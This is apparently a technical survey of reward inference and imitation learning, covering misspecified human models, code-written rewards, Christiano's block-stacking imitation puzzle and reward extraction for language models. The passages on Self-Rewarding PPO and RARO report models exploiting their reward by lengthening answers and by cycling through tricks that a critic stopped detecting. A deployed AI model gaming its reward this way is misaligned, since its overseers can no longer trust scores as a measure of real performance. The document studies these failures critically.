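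Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.91 but the robot assumes 0.90. The robot could infer a reward that includes an extra 900 for stepping into the doorway and −1,000 for stepping out of it on the next step. With a factor of 0.90 these cancel exactly, so the reward fits the person's behaviour as well as one without them. With the person's real factor, they add up to 900 − 910, or −10. This penalty would outweigh any real preference for the doorway route worth less than 10 points. If the two numbers were a thousand times larger, the penalty would be 10,000.

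Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and near 0.5 for almost all pairs of unrelated rewards. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, no model that ignores shaping can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true of errors about how the environment works, for the reason given in the slippery floor example.

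Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. With β = 1, someone who values tea 0.01 more than coffee chooses it 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time, so a slight misjudgement of the frequencies reverses the inferred goal. Neither person cares much about the choice, but excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping, with only a tiny part that affects behaviour.

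These theorems concern the worst case. An algorithm biased towards small numbers would probably not infer a 1,000-point penalty for leaving doorways. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of the negative results, but the limits must not exclude the person's real reward.

### A more hopeful answer

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also start with a negative result. They show that, for tasks with continuous actions and any finite set of recordings, a demonstrator can be almost identical to the assumed model in every state and still lead the robot to infer a badly wrong reward. This demonstrator differs from the model precisely at the recorded actions, which Hong and colleagues consider an unlikely coincidence, so they then examine more natural conditions.

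They assume that the reward depends on some parameters θ and that one value, θ\*, fits the true demonstrator best. They also assume *strong log-concavity*, which is roughly the condition that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a person who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The average error in the inferred value θ̃ then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^{*}\rVert^{2}\right]\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)\right]$$

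where π\* is the person's real policy, π̃ is the assumed one, and *c* is larger when the condition holds more strongly. Halving the error in the model of the person halves the limit on the error in the reward.

This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because the two papers make different assumptions.

| | Skalse and Abate (2024) | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | Any, including shaped versions of each other | Those with one best-fitting set of parameters |
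| Size of an error | How differently the rewards rank policies | Squared distance between parameters |
| Guarantee | Must hold for every reward | Holds on average over recordings |

If the only unknown is how much the tea is worth, the inferred reward can't include large numbers that cancel at the doorway. Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems many rewards fit equally well. They also criticise the use of squared distance, because multiplying a reward by 1,000 puts it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies, and two tiny rewards can be very close yet rank policies in opposite orders.

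Hong and colleagues also derive a limit for a wrong discount factor, but it can be very loose. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the limit allows a Kullback–Leibler divergence of up to 11 between the two policies, and the formula above multiplies this by 2/*c*. The experiments are therefore better evidence that small errors do little damage.

In one set of simulations, people walked across a grid with a goal of unknown value, a nearer stopping place worth 1, and lava. Each step had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated this chance and others were short-sighted, but the robot inferring the goal's value assumed that they were noisily rational. The error in its estimate grew steadily as the bias increased.

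The tests with human data used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and the robot had to infer where the pad was. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing and trained a single policy to copy them all. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred pad position fell as the researchers shifted the assumed model of the player from a near-optimal pilot towards the copied human policy.

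This is encouraging, but the robot had to infer only one number. The improved models were also mixtures of a near-optimal pilot and the correct answer, so they were certain to improve in the right direction. Researchers modelling real people can't build such mixtures because they don't have the correct answer.

*Human irrationality* (2021) tested a larger and perhaps more typical error, assuming Boltzmann rationality when the person has some other bias. In random environments and a simulated driving task, the robot inferred the reward far less accurately under this assumption than when it knew the person's actual bias. In one example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead goes to a small reward nearby because they can't see the large one further away. The robot concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. The default model of the person may therefore be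 far from good enough, and improving it can help a lot.

### Rewards written as code

If the robot can't be sure of the goal, perhaps a person could check it. Most modern IRL methods make this difficult because they store the reward in a neural network. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write the reward as a Python program.

The language model first writes several candidate reward programs from some demonstrations, and an evolutionary search then improves them. Each program gets a score for giving high rewards to the demonstrator's states and low rewards to other states, mostly from an agent acting at random. The language model rewrites each program using the states on which it did badly, and the search keeps the best versions. If necessary, an agent trains on the best program, and its runs become new examples of what not to reward.

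Sapora and colleagues tested the method on BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". They compared it with GAIL and with training on the true reward. The table shows success rates after training.

| Task | True reward | GRACE, 8 demonstrations | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Open two doors in order | 100% | 100% | 37% |
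| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Put an object between two others | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Swap two balls between rooms | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GRACE needed very few demonstrations, and training with its reward usually worked about as well as training with the true reward. It was less suited to bodies with many joints. On a simulated humanoid, it scored about 5,900 at best, while GAIL scored about 6,500 with 200 demonstrations. The BabyAI demonstrations came from a program that solves each task optimally, so these tests don't show how well GRACE works with demonstrations from someone like Alice.

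Even with a perfect demonstrator, GRACE sometimes got the goal wrong. In the task with two doors, it often proposed a reward that ignored the order in which they were opened. In the task with two balls, it sometimes rewarded picking them up and dropping them anywhere. A randomly acting agent seldom opens both doors or picks up and drops both balls, so these rewards could still separate the demonstrations from the other runs. Sapora and colleagues say that one suitable counterexample is enough to fix each mistake, but someone has to notice the mistake before they can supply one.

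A reward written as readable code is easier to check. One reward program, for the task of setting a timer on an Android phone, gives the full reward as soon as the right digits are on the screen, even if the timer isn't running. A reader can find this quickly but can't tell from the code whether it is a mistake, because that depends on what the user meant by "set a timer". The program also assumes one minute if it finds no number in the instruction, which a user might want to know.

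The published program for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is less informative. It adds and subtracts points for numbered features of the robot's state, with comments noting which values are typical of the demonstrator. It works much like a discriminator written in Python, and a reader who doesn't know what "feature 5" measures can't tell whether the goal is to hop forwards or stand still. One comment also misleadingly describes a bonus for negative values of feature 0, when the code below it subtracts points for them. A value of −1 loses 2.5 points in total, compared with 2 for +1. An agent trained with GRACE still scored nearly as well on Hopper as one trained on the true reward, so its performance wouldn't have revealed the error.

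Inspecting a program can therefore show what it rewards, but not whether the demonstrator wanted that. A reader choosing between a program that rewards dry squares and one that rewards the upper side of the kitchen will choose the dry squares, because people generally dislike wet feet. The reader's knowledge of people supplies a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for. The language model that writes the code probably makes similar assumptions, because it learned from human text. But a reader who doesn't know that the café was closed could find nothing wrong with a program that rewards going for a walk.

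## What is rewarded when the agent cannot do what the demonstrator did?

A robot may lack the speed or strength to do what a person did, even when it has exact information about what the person did and why. *Learning from Observation* points out that if the robot's motors are weaker than human muscles, there may be no action that takes it from the person's present state to the person's next one. The best that training can then achieve is the closest match the robot is capable of.

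In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a case where the closest imitation seems to be the robot's worst option. A person stacks some blocks in about three seconds on 95% of attempts, and on the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can either stack the blocks in ten seconds or fail almost exactly as the person does. Christiano argues that, by many natural standards, the best imitation is to fail every time. Always failing maximizes the probability that the robot and the person do the same thing, minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their behaviour, and makes them hardest to tell apart.

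### How often should the robot fail?

Suppose the robot fails on a share *q* of its attempts, and its failures look identical to the person's.

| | Fast stack | Slow stack | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Robot | 0 | 1 − *q* | *q* |

Here is how five measures of likeness score the robot. For the first, higher is better, and for the others, lower is better.

| Measure | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.05 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 1 |
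|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing the same thing | 0 | 0.25% | 2.5% | 5% |
| KL divergence, robot first | infinite | infinite | infinite | 3.0 |
| KL divergence, person first | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Total variation distance | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The robot and the person can only do the same thing if both fail, which has probability 0.05*q*, where *q* is the robot's probability of failing. Christiano is right that this is highest when the robot always fails. But the probability of matching is an odd measure of similarity even for a robot that can stack quickly. That robot would match the person with probability 0.95(1 − *q*) + 0.05*q*, which is highest when the robot never fails, even though the person sometimes does.

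With the robot first, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{robot}\,\|\,\text{person})=(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0}+q\log\frac{q}{0.05}$$

With the robot first, the divergence is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. Only a robot that always fails gets a finite divergence, log 20, or about 3.0. With the person first, the divergence is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot never stacks quickly, so this order gives no reason to prefer one failure rate to another.

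That second order matters because log loss minimises the divergence in that order. In practice, a model rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero. If the robot had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fast stack, the divergence would be 6.51 with a failure rate of 5% and 6.36 if it failed the rest of the time, so the robot that almost always fails would again score better, though only slightly. Behaviour cloning wouldn't necessarily produce such a robot, however, because it scores each movement and not the whole attempt. The robot would try to move as fast as the person, and the pile might collapse.

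Christiano's third standard, how hard it is to tell the robot from the person, depends on how the classifier is scored. Given equal numbers of attempts from each, the best possible classifier is right 97.5% of the time for every robot failure rate from 5% to 100%, because the total variation distance stays at 0.95 throughout that range. A robot that always fails therefore only ties with one that fails as often as the person.

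The Jensen–Shannon divergence (here half the sum given for GAIL) does break the tie in favour of failing. If GAIL's discriminator classified whole attempts, a slow stack would always receive a reward of 0, because the discriminator would identify it as the robot's. A collapse would always receive a higher reward, log(1 + 0.05/*q*), which is 0.69 when the robot fails 5% of the time and 0.05 when it always fails.

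So Christiano's claim holds for three of the five measures. Of the other two, one can't be used to rank the robots and the other gives a tie. But the robot that always stacks the blocks isn't the outright best on any of the five, and it is strictly the worst on three.

### How alike are a slow stack and a fast one?

A slow stack counts as completely different from a fast one under all five measures, and this is the weakest point in the argument. If the designer records only the final arrangement of the blocks, the two kinds of stack become the same, and a failure rate of 5% then gives a perfect match on the last four measures.

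A measure that allows for near matches may also help. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing the robot's attempts with the person's. Suppose a slow stack is at a distance of 1 from a fast stack, and a collapse is at a distance of 10 from either. If the person stacks fast but fails 5% of the time, the Wasserstein distance is 0.95 for a robot that stacks slowly and also fails 5% of the time, and 9.5 for a robot that always fails.

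The result still depends on how the designer measures distance. Suppose the designer compares only how long each attempt takes, and a collapse takes two seconds. A collapse is then one second away from a fast stack, while a slow stack is seven seconds away. The average distance from the demonstrations is now 0.95 for always failing and 6.65 for failing 5% of the time. To choose the right measure, the designer has to know that the pile must stand, however long it takes to build.

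Another option is to have the person demonstrate by operating the robot remotely, since they can't make it stack in three seconds either. Christiano suggests remote control for a different purpose, to define what it means for a person to be "in the AI's situation". He also notes that robots already do things that a person would find very difficult to make them do by hand. A robot may also be unable to repeat a demonstration given on another robot of the same model. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that wear and manufacturing flaws can make two such robots move differently.

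Christiano's fallback is to maximise a score. The robot could infer the person's goal and pursue it, or a rater could score how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. With either method, the robot would probably stack slowly rather than cause a collapse. But the person never stacks slowly, so the designer could no longer promise that the robot does only what the person would do. Christiano also wants to avoid some of the problems of maximisation, so he looks for ways to repair imitation.

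### Only humans collect stars

In his Arbital comparison of imitation with Abbeel and Ng's method, Christiano describes a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star, which the agent can't learn to do. A classifier might learn the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". An agent trained to satisfy this rule will chase stars it can't get and may end up with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score another way.

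*Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) tested something very similar in a simulated grid where a star is worth 1 point, a plus sign 0.9 and a dot 0.2. The learner tries to match the teacher's feature counts but also avoids certain squares near the stars. Here are the average rewards of an unrestricted learner and four learners, each with more squares to avoid than the last.

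| Learner | Teacher ignores the restriction | Teacher allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Mildest restriction | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| Second | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| Third | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| Strictest | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The learner in the second row could have earned 7.20, nearly as much as the unrestricted learner, but it earned almost nothing.

The arithmetic of feature matching explains why. Suppose the teacher collects eight stars and no plus signs, and the learner can't collect stars. If it collects *p* plus signs, the distance between its counts and the teacher's is

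$$\sqrt{(0-8)^2+(p-0)^2}$$

which is smallest when *p* is 0. Each plus sign makes the learner less like the teacher, so the best imitator collects nothing at all. This is close to Christiano's always-failing robot, although these learners were avoiding squares they disliked, not squares they were physically unable to reach.

### Meeting halfway

Christiano proposes fixing this by having the human player stop collecting stars. The player learns what the classifier labels "human", either by inspecting it or by playing the game and watching its output, and then tries to score as highly as possible while looking like the AI. The classifier trains again on the new demonstrations, and the process repeats. In the block example, the person would deliberately stack slowly so that the robot could copy a successful attempt.

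Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns this into a game for three players. Hugh, the human, tries to pass for the AI while always completing the task. Arthur, the AI, tries to pass for Hugh. Eva, the evaluator, tries to tell them apart. If she ends up unable to do so, and she can recognise success, then Arthur must be completing the task too. The game can also end with Hugh or Arthur stuck.

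The method can teach only what Christiano calls the "intersection" of the two players' abilities, which may be much smaller than what either can do alone. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way to move. Hugh also needs to understand what distinguishes him from Arthur, so Eva has to provide detailed feedback, explain her judgements or use a model simple enough to read. With a linear classifier, Hugh might just look at the weights. In harder cases, he might need AI assistance. For example, he could direct a game character with instructions such as "move to point X" instead of controlling every step.

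Tschiatschek and colleagues show that a teacher doesn't need to know the learner's restrictions in advance if it can see what the learner does after each lesson. In their simulations, two ways of adjusting the demonstrations brought the learner close to the best result possible within its restrictions. A teacher that can't see what the learner does generally can't do better than one that ignores the restrictions.

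If the teacher is a trained policy, the adjustment can be automatic. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing et al., 2024) subtracts a penalty from the teacher's reward when its actions differ from those the student would choose. In the paper's maze, only the teacher can tell lava from a safe path. Without the penalty, the teacher takes the path as a shortcut, which the student can't follow reliably. With the penalty, the teacher walks around the whole area, which is slower but easy to copy.

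The penalty forces the teacher to trade its own success against being easy to imitate. Mammadov and colleagues compared this method with RAIL, which instead limits what the teacher can use. On the task where the agent had to turn to see obstacles, students of the penalised teacher succeeded 74% of the time, far more often than with behaviour cloning but less often than with RAIL. On a simulated running task with partly masked images, the penalty cut the teacher's return from about 2,190 to 960. RAIL's teacher reached 2,630 and its student 2,510.

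Another student received the task reward plus a bonus for agreeing with an unadapted teacher. It never succeeded on the turning task, while a student given only the task reward succeeded every time. An imitation term can therefore do harm even when the agent is also rewarded for the right outcome.

All these teachers were programs. A person may find it much harder to behave like a half-trained robot, and Christiano's game assumes that the person can do this and still succeed.

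### Demonstrations that are too fast

*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most similar to the slow block-stacker. A simulated point has to reach a goal 8 metres away, and the episode ends if it exceeds its speed limit. Ten demonstrations stay within the limit, and ten follow nearly the same path too fast. In a second test, the demonstrations follow five different paths, only two of which the point can follow.

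Their method estimates which demonstrations the agent can reproduce. A neural network learns to reconstruct the agent's own movements, and demonstrated movements that it reconstructs badly get less weight in the discriminator's training. As the agent gains experience, the network identifies more of the demonstrations as feasible. The comparison method learns the weights with a technique designed for demonstrations of mixed quality.

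| Task | Plain adversarial imitation | Weighted by quality | Weighted by feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two speeds | 15% | 20% | 90% |
| Five paths | 50% | 20% | 100% |

The plain method did badly even though the agent could fully reproduce half the demonstrations of the first task. This supports Christiano's broader concern that behaviour the agent can't copy may interfere with learning the behaviour it can copy. The result also held for a real four-legged robot that had to walk to an object and pick it up, using human demonstrations that included deliberately difficult movements. The feasibility-weighted policy succeeded on 30 of 40 attempts, while each of the other policies succeeded on 6.

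But a perfect feasibility filter would backfire on the blocks. The slow robot can reproduce only the failed attempts, so the filter would discard the successes and leave only collapsing piles to train on.

An earlier method has the same limitation. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm with three joints that learns to shelve a book from demonstrations by an arm with seven. The simpler arm can copy the demonstrations that go over the shelf, but it may hit the books already there if it tries to follow those that go around them. Cao and colleagues give more weight to the demonstrations that the arm can follow closely, but they assume that imitating the useful ones is enough to learn the best policy, which isn't true in Christiano's example.

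### Doing as well as the agent can

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues ask what an imitator can guarantee when none of its possible policies matches the demonstrator's. They prove that one method's expected loss is limited by how close the best available policy comes:

$$J(\text{demonstrator})-J(\text{agent})\ \le\ \frac{3}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{\pi}\lVert\rho_\pi-\rho_E\rVert_1+\text{sampling error}$$

Here rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the double bars stand for twice the total variation distance between the two occupancy measures. More demonstrations reduce the sampling error but not the first term.

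This is reassuring only if the agent can come close to matching the demonstrator. If each block-stacking attempt counts as a single action, with no later steps to discount, the closest robot is at a distance of 1.9. The bound then allows a loss of 5.7, but a robot can lose at most 1 on one attempt, so the theorem doesn't rule out the robot that always fails.

The method is also too slow to use with neural networks, because it compares every pair of policies. No efficient alternative exists without further assumptions about the task, since the number of trials needed can grow exponentially with the task's length, even if the agent can ask how good each action would be for the demonstrator.

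Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore also study a more practical approach, which chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over a set of candidate rewards. In the block example, the best policy depends on which candidates are included. If the only candidate gives 1 for a standing pile at any speed, the person's average reward is 0.95 and the robot's is 1 − *q*. The robot's best policy is then never to fail, and it outperforms the person. If the candidates include every possible reward for the three outcomes, the worst-case loss is again the total variation distance, and always failing is tied for the best policy.

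The experiments address a different problem, that of where the agent should practise. In one, a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze, but a barrier blocks the demonstrator's route. An existing method speeds up learning by starting practice runs from states the demonstrator visited, but this wastes effort if the robot can't reach those states. The only approach that solved the maze by practice was to start from states on a route the robot could take.

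These tests suggest that a reward based on unattainable demonstrations can still produce useful behaviour when the agent starts practising from the right states. But those states came from the best policy available to the robot, so somebody had already solved the task. The tests also don't show whether a perfect imitator would choose to fail.

### Imitating a person who has help

The agent may also be able to do more than the demonstrator. Christiano argues that imitation could take an AI system beyond human level, contrary to a common objection, because the demonstrator can use AI too. One system might learn basic movements, such as picking up a block. A person could then demonstrate a longer task by instructing that system, and a second system could learn from these demonstrations how to combine the movements. The person could use the second system in the next round of demonstrations, and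 so on. In principle, the final system could far outperform any unaided person, though Christiano calls it a big open question whether this approach would make full use of what AI can do.

This could help the block-stacker, because if the person uses the robot's own slow stacking skill as a tool, the robot can reproduce every demonstration.

However, better demonstrations can also be impossible for the agent to match. Suppose a person answers a difficult question with help from a hundred copies of an AI model, each of which works on one part for an hour. A single copy then trains to produce the whole answer in a minute. If it can't, it is in the same position as the slow robot, and the closest match it can produce may be one of the team's failures. To avoid this, the team would have to improve its demonstrations only as fast as the model can learn to match them.

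## How can written demonstrations become a reward for a language model?

A written demonstration gives one good answer to a prompt but no score for any other answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only trains the model to predict the demonstrator's text, so it doesn't need such a score. A reward that could score any answer would also let the model learn from its own attempts. Some methods derive this reward from the fine-tuned model's probabilities, and others compare the model's answers with the demonstrations.

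### Writing as a sequence of decisions

In SFT, the state *s* is the prompt and the text so far, and the action *a* is the next token, to which the model gives a probability π(*a* | *s*). Adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, so chance plays no part in what happens after an action. SFT maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\left[\sum_{t}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

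which is behaviour cloning with log loss, so the model's errors can compound as a robot's do.

### Fine-tuning as inverse Q-learning

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that SFT is also a form of inverse reinforcement learning. They use inverse Q-learning, which searches for a function *Q*(*s*, *a*) instead of searching for a reward directly. *Q* is the reward for writing token *a* plus the value *V* of the longer text that results. The value of a text is

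$$V(s)=\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}$$

which is the highest return available from there on, counting a bonus for acting randomly. The policy that achieves this return satisfies log π(*a* | *s*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

Inverse Q-learning picks the *Q* that makes the demonstrator look as good as possible compared with the best policy:

$$J(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\left[\sum_{t}\bigl(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\bigr)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[V(s_0)\right]$$

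The sum is the demonstrator's return, because the reward for a token is *Q* minus the value of the text that follows. The last term is the best return available from the prompt. Each term of the sum can also be written as

$$Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})=\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})$$

Adding these up over an answer cancels all the values except the first, *V*(*s*<sub>0</sub>), and the last, which is zero because the answer has ended. *V*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) then cancels with the last term of *J*, leaving only the sum of the log-probabilities, which is exactly what SFT maximises.

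The proof requires that later tokens count as much as earlier ones. With a discount, the same steps would lead to a version of SFT that gives later tokens less weight. The proof also relies on the fact that adding a given token to a given text always produces the same result, which makes the cancellation exact for every answer. Inverse Q-learning must not include a regulariser that favours some rewards over others.

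The result is correct, but it tells us little about what the demonstrator wanted. Suppose the reward for each token is log π(*a* | *s*). Then every *V* is zero, and the best policy, counting the bonus for randomness, is π itself. The same construction works for any language model, even an untrained one. It resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation of human behavior in which a person wants only to do exactly what they do at each moment.

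### Subtracting a half-trained model

The log-probability under the fine-tuned model differs from the reward in the proof only by potential-based shaping, so both rank complete answers to a prompt in the same order. But maximising the log-probability without the bonus for randomness leads to short answers, because a token's log-probability is never positive and so each extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. For example, five tokens with a probability of 0.5 each score higher (−3.5) than fifty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each (−5.3). The bonus would offset this because long answers far outnumber short ones, but the best policy would then be the fine-tuned model again.

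Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s)$$

A token earns a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more likely. If its probability rose from 0.6 to 0.75, the reward is 0.22, and if it fell from 0.02 to 0.005, the reward is −1.39. Measuring the change from an earlier checkpoint or a later one, instead of from the halfway point, worked less well.

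In one example, Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours of the week and 1.2 times as much for overtime, and she works 45 hours. In the correct answer, her overtime pay is 5 × 1.2 × $10 = $60 and her total pay is $460. The researchers changed 1.2 to 2.2, which raised the overtime pay to $110 and the total to $510. The reward was low at the first "2" of "2.2" and changed little on most other tokens, although the wrong total also scored lower than the right one. This is a single error that the researchers inserted by hand, so it doesn't show how often the reward is low at a mistake.

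Their training method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, has the fine-tuned model write new answers to the same 100,000 prompts. It then makes each token more or less likely according to the rewards from that token to the end of the answer. GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the SFT model's, with ties counting as half a win. Here are the win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions.

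| Base model | Dense-Path REINFORCE | One reward at the end | No checkpoint subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 57.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.3% | 55.9% | 46.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.0% | 46.6% | 44.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 65.6% | 50.6% |

On two other sets of prompts, the full method won 55% to 67% of comparisons. Without the checkpoint, it did no better than SFT, as expected given the bias towards short answers.

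In the middle column, the last token receives the whole answer's reward. With no discount, this should push the model in the same direction on average as scoring each token separately, because a token can't affect the rewards that came before it. Scoring tokens separately mainly reduces the noise in training, which seems to have mattered a lot for Mistral and little for Gemma.

### How much does the guarantee guarantee?

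Li and colleagues also offer a guarantee that raising the extracted reward improves the true one:

$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \text{measured gain}-2H\varepsilon$$

Here *H* is the length of the answer and ε is the largest error in the reward for any token in any text. For an answer of 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, the slack is 2 × 500 × 0.01 = 10. The measured reward must rise by more than 10 per answer, or 0.02 per token, before the formula guarantees any improvement. If the reward for one token in one unusual text is off by 1, the slack becomes 1,000. Nobody can calculate ε in practice, because the true reward is unknown.

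Subtracting the checkpoint also creates an error of its own, because it can change which answer ranks first.

| | Log-probability, fine-tuned model | Log-probability, checkpoint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | −10 | −10.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | −20 | −22 | 2 |

The reward in the proof is higher for A than for B, but the reward used in training reverses that order. Another theorem bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy, but it needs a strongly convex regulariser, which the proof about SFT leaves out. The win rates are therefore much better evidence for the method than the guarantees are.

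### Subtracting the pretrained model

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, subtract the log-probability under the original pretrained model instead of under a checkpoint. They then train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

A formula in the tutorial by Zeng and colleagues shows where this leads. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy is proportional to π<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*r*/β</sup>, where π<sub>0</sub> is the reference model. If that is the fine-tuned model and β is 0.5, one of the settings Zhang, Qiu and colleagues used, the best policy is

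$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{pretrained}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{2}$$

for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. So if fine-tuning doubled an answer's probability, reinforcement learning would multiply it by four more, before rescaling. It continues in the direction that fine-tuning started, whether or not that direction was right. Actual training takes small steps and may stop well short of this optimum.

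The method can use prompts that have no demonstrations. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on one dataset and then trained it further on prompts from another. Its average score over four kinds of task rose from 30.0 to 32.4. Continuing SFT for six passes through the data instead of two lowered the average to 24.2. With Llama 3 8B, the share of instructions followed rose from 28% to 41%, but accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 26% to 18% when the model reasoned before answering.

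When Zhang, Qiu and colleagues rewarded each token separately, answers kept getting longer. Nearly every token earned a reward of zero or more, so the model could easily increase the total by writing more. Raw log-probability has the opposite bias, toward shorter answers. They fixed the length problem by giving the reward for the whole answer to the token that ends it.

But the total reward is the same either way, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A longer answer can still earn more, although PPO may pass a single reward at the end back to earlier tokens more weakly. The results suggest that some length bias remained. In a test where the Llama model had first learned from some GPT-4 answers to similar prompts, its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 14.3% to 23.5%, but its length-corrected win rate fell slightly, from 19.7% to 19.2%.

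### A critic that sees both answers

Unlike these rewards, the one in *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) checks a new answer against a demonstration. Its method, RARO, uses a critic that receives a question with two answers, one from the demonstrator and one from the model. The critic reasons in writing, then either picks the answer it judges to be the demonstrator's or declares a tie. The same language model writes the new answer and acts as the critic.

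In the maths experiments, the critic receives a reward of 1 for correctly picking the demonstrator's answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie, so a tie has the higher expected reward unless the critic's chance of being correct is above 55%. The model receives 1 if the critic picks its answer instead of the demonstrator's, and 0.6 for a tie. When the two answers are identical, the critic has only a 50% chance of picking correctly, so a tie is the expected result. The tie option avoids a weakness of GAIL-style discriminators, whose judgements become noisy guesses as the agent approaches the demonstrator.

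The table compares RARO with SFT and with reinforcement learning from a *verifier*, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. In Countdown, the model must use arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers. DeepMath is a collection of harder maths problems. The poetry figure is how often GPT-5 chose the model's poem over the human original.

| Task and model size | SFT | RARO | Verifier |
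|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

The comparison with SFT on maths is less impressive than it looks, because the demonstrations contained only final answers. SFT therefore taught the model to answer without showing any working, while RARO let it reason for up to 2,048 tokens. On DeepMath, the 7-billion-parameter model was slightly worse after SFT than before it (42.3% against 44.2%). On Countdown, RARO scored only 33.1% with 256 reasoning tokens, well below SFT, and matched SFT with 512. RARO's ability to teach reasoning from answers alone is still useful, since many datasets contain only answers.

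The critic can fail in the same ways as other discriminators. Cai and colleagues take half of the critic's training pairs from the model's past answers. Without these, the model cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected, until the critic rated every comparison a tie and learning stopped. The smaller model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with SFT. Even with the past answers, rewards swung up and down during training on poetry.

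### Rewarding the steps of an argument

RARO scores only the answer, but some demonstrations also show the reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses such demonstrations to train a critic that can score every token. Its method, R-AIRL, uses the AIRL reward, log *D* − log(1 − *D*).

A critic trained only to tell the demonstrator's text from the model's could do so by style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore count the model's reasoning as a positive example if it reaches the same final answer as the demonstration. The negative examples are model reasoning that reaches a different answer and demonstrations with deliberate errors, such as a changed number.

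Rewarding only the last token usually worked better than rewarding every token or every fifteenth token. Each cell below gives accuracy after SFT, after R-AIRL with the last-token reward, and after training with a verifier.

| Model | School maths | Mixed subjects | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.1 / 85.8 / 89.0 | 48.1 / 48.5 / 53.5 | 65.4 / 67.1 / 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 / 80.6 / 83.3 | 47.2 / 43.3 / 48.4 | 79.5 / 77.6 / 82.8 |
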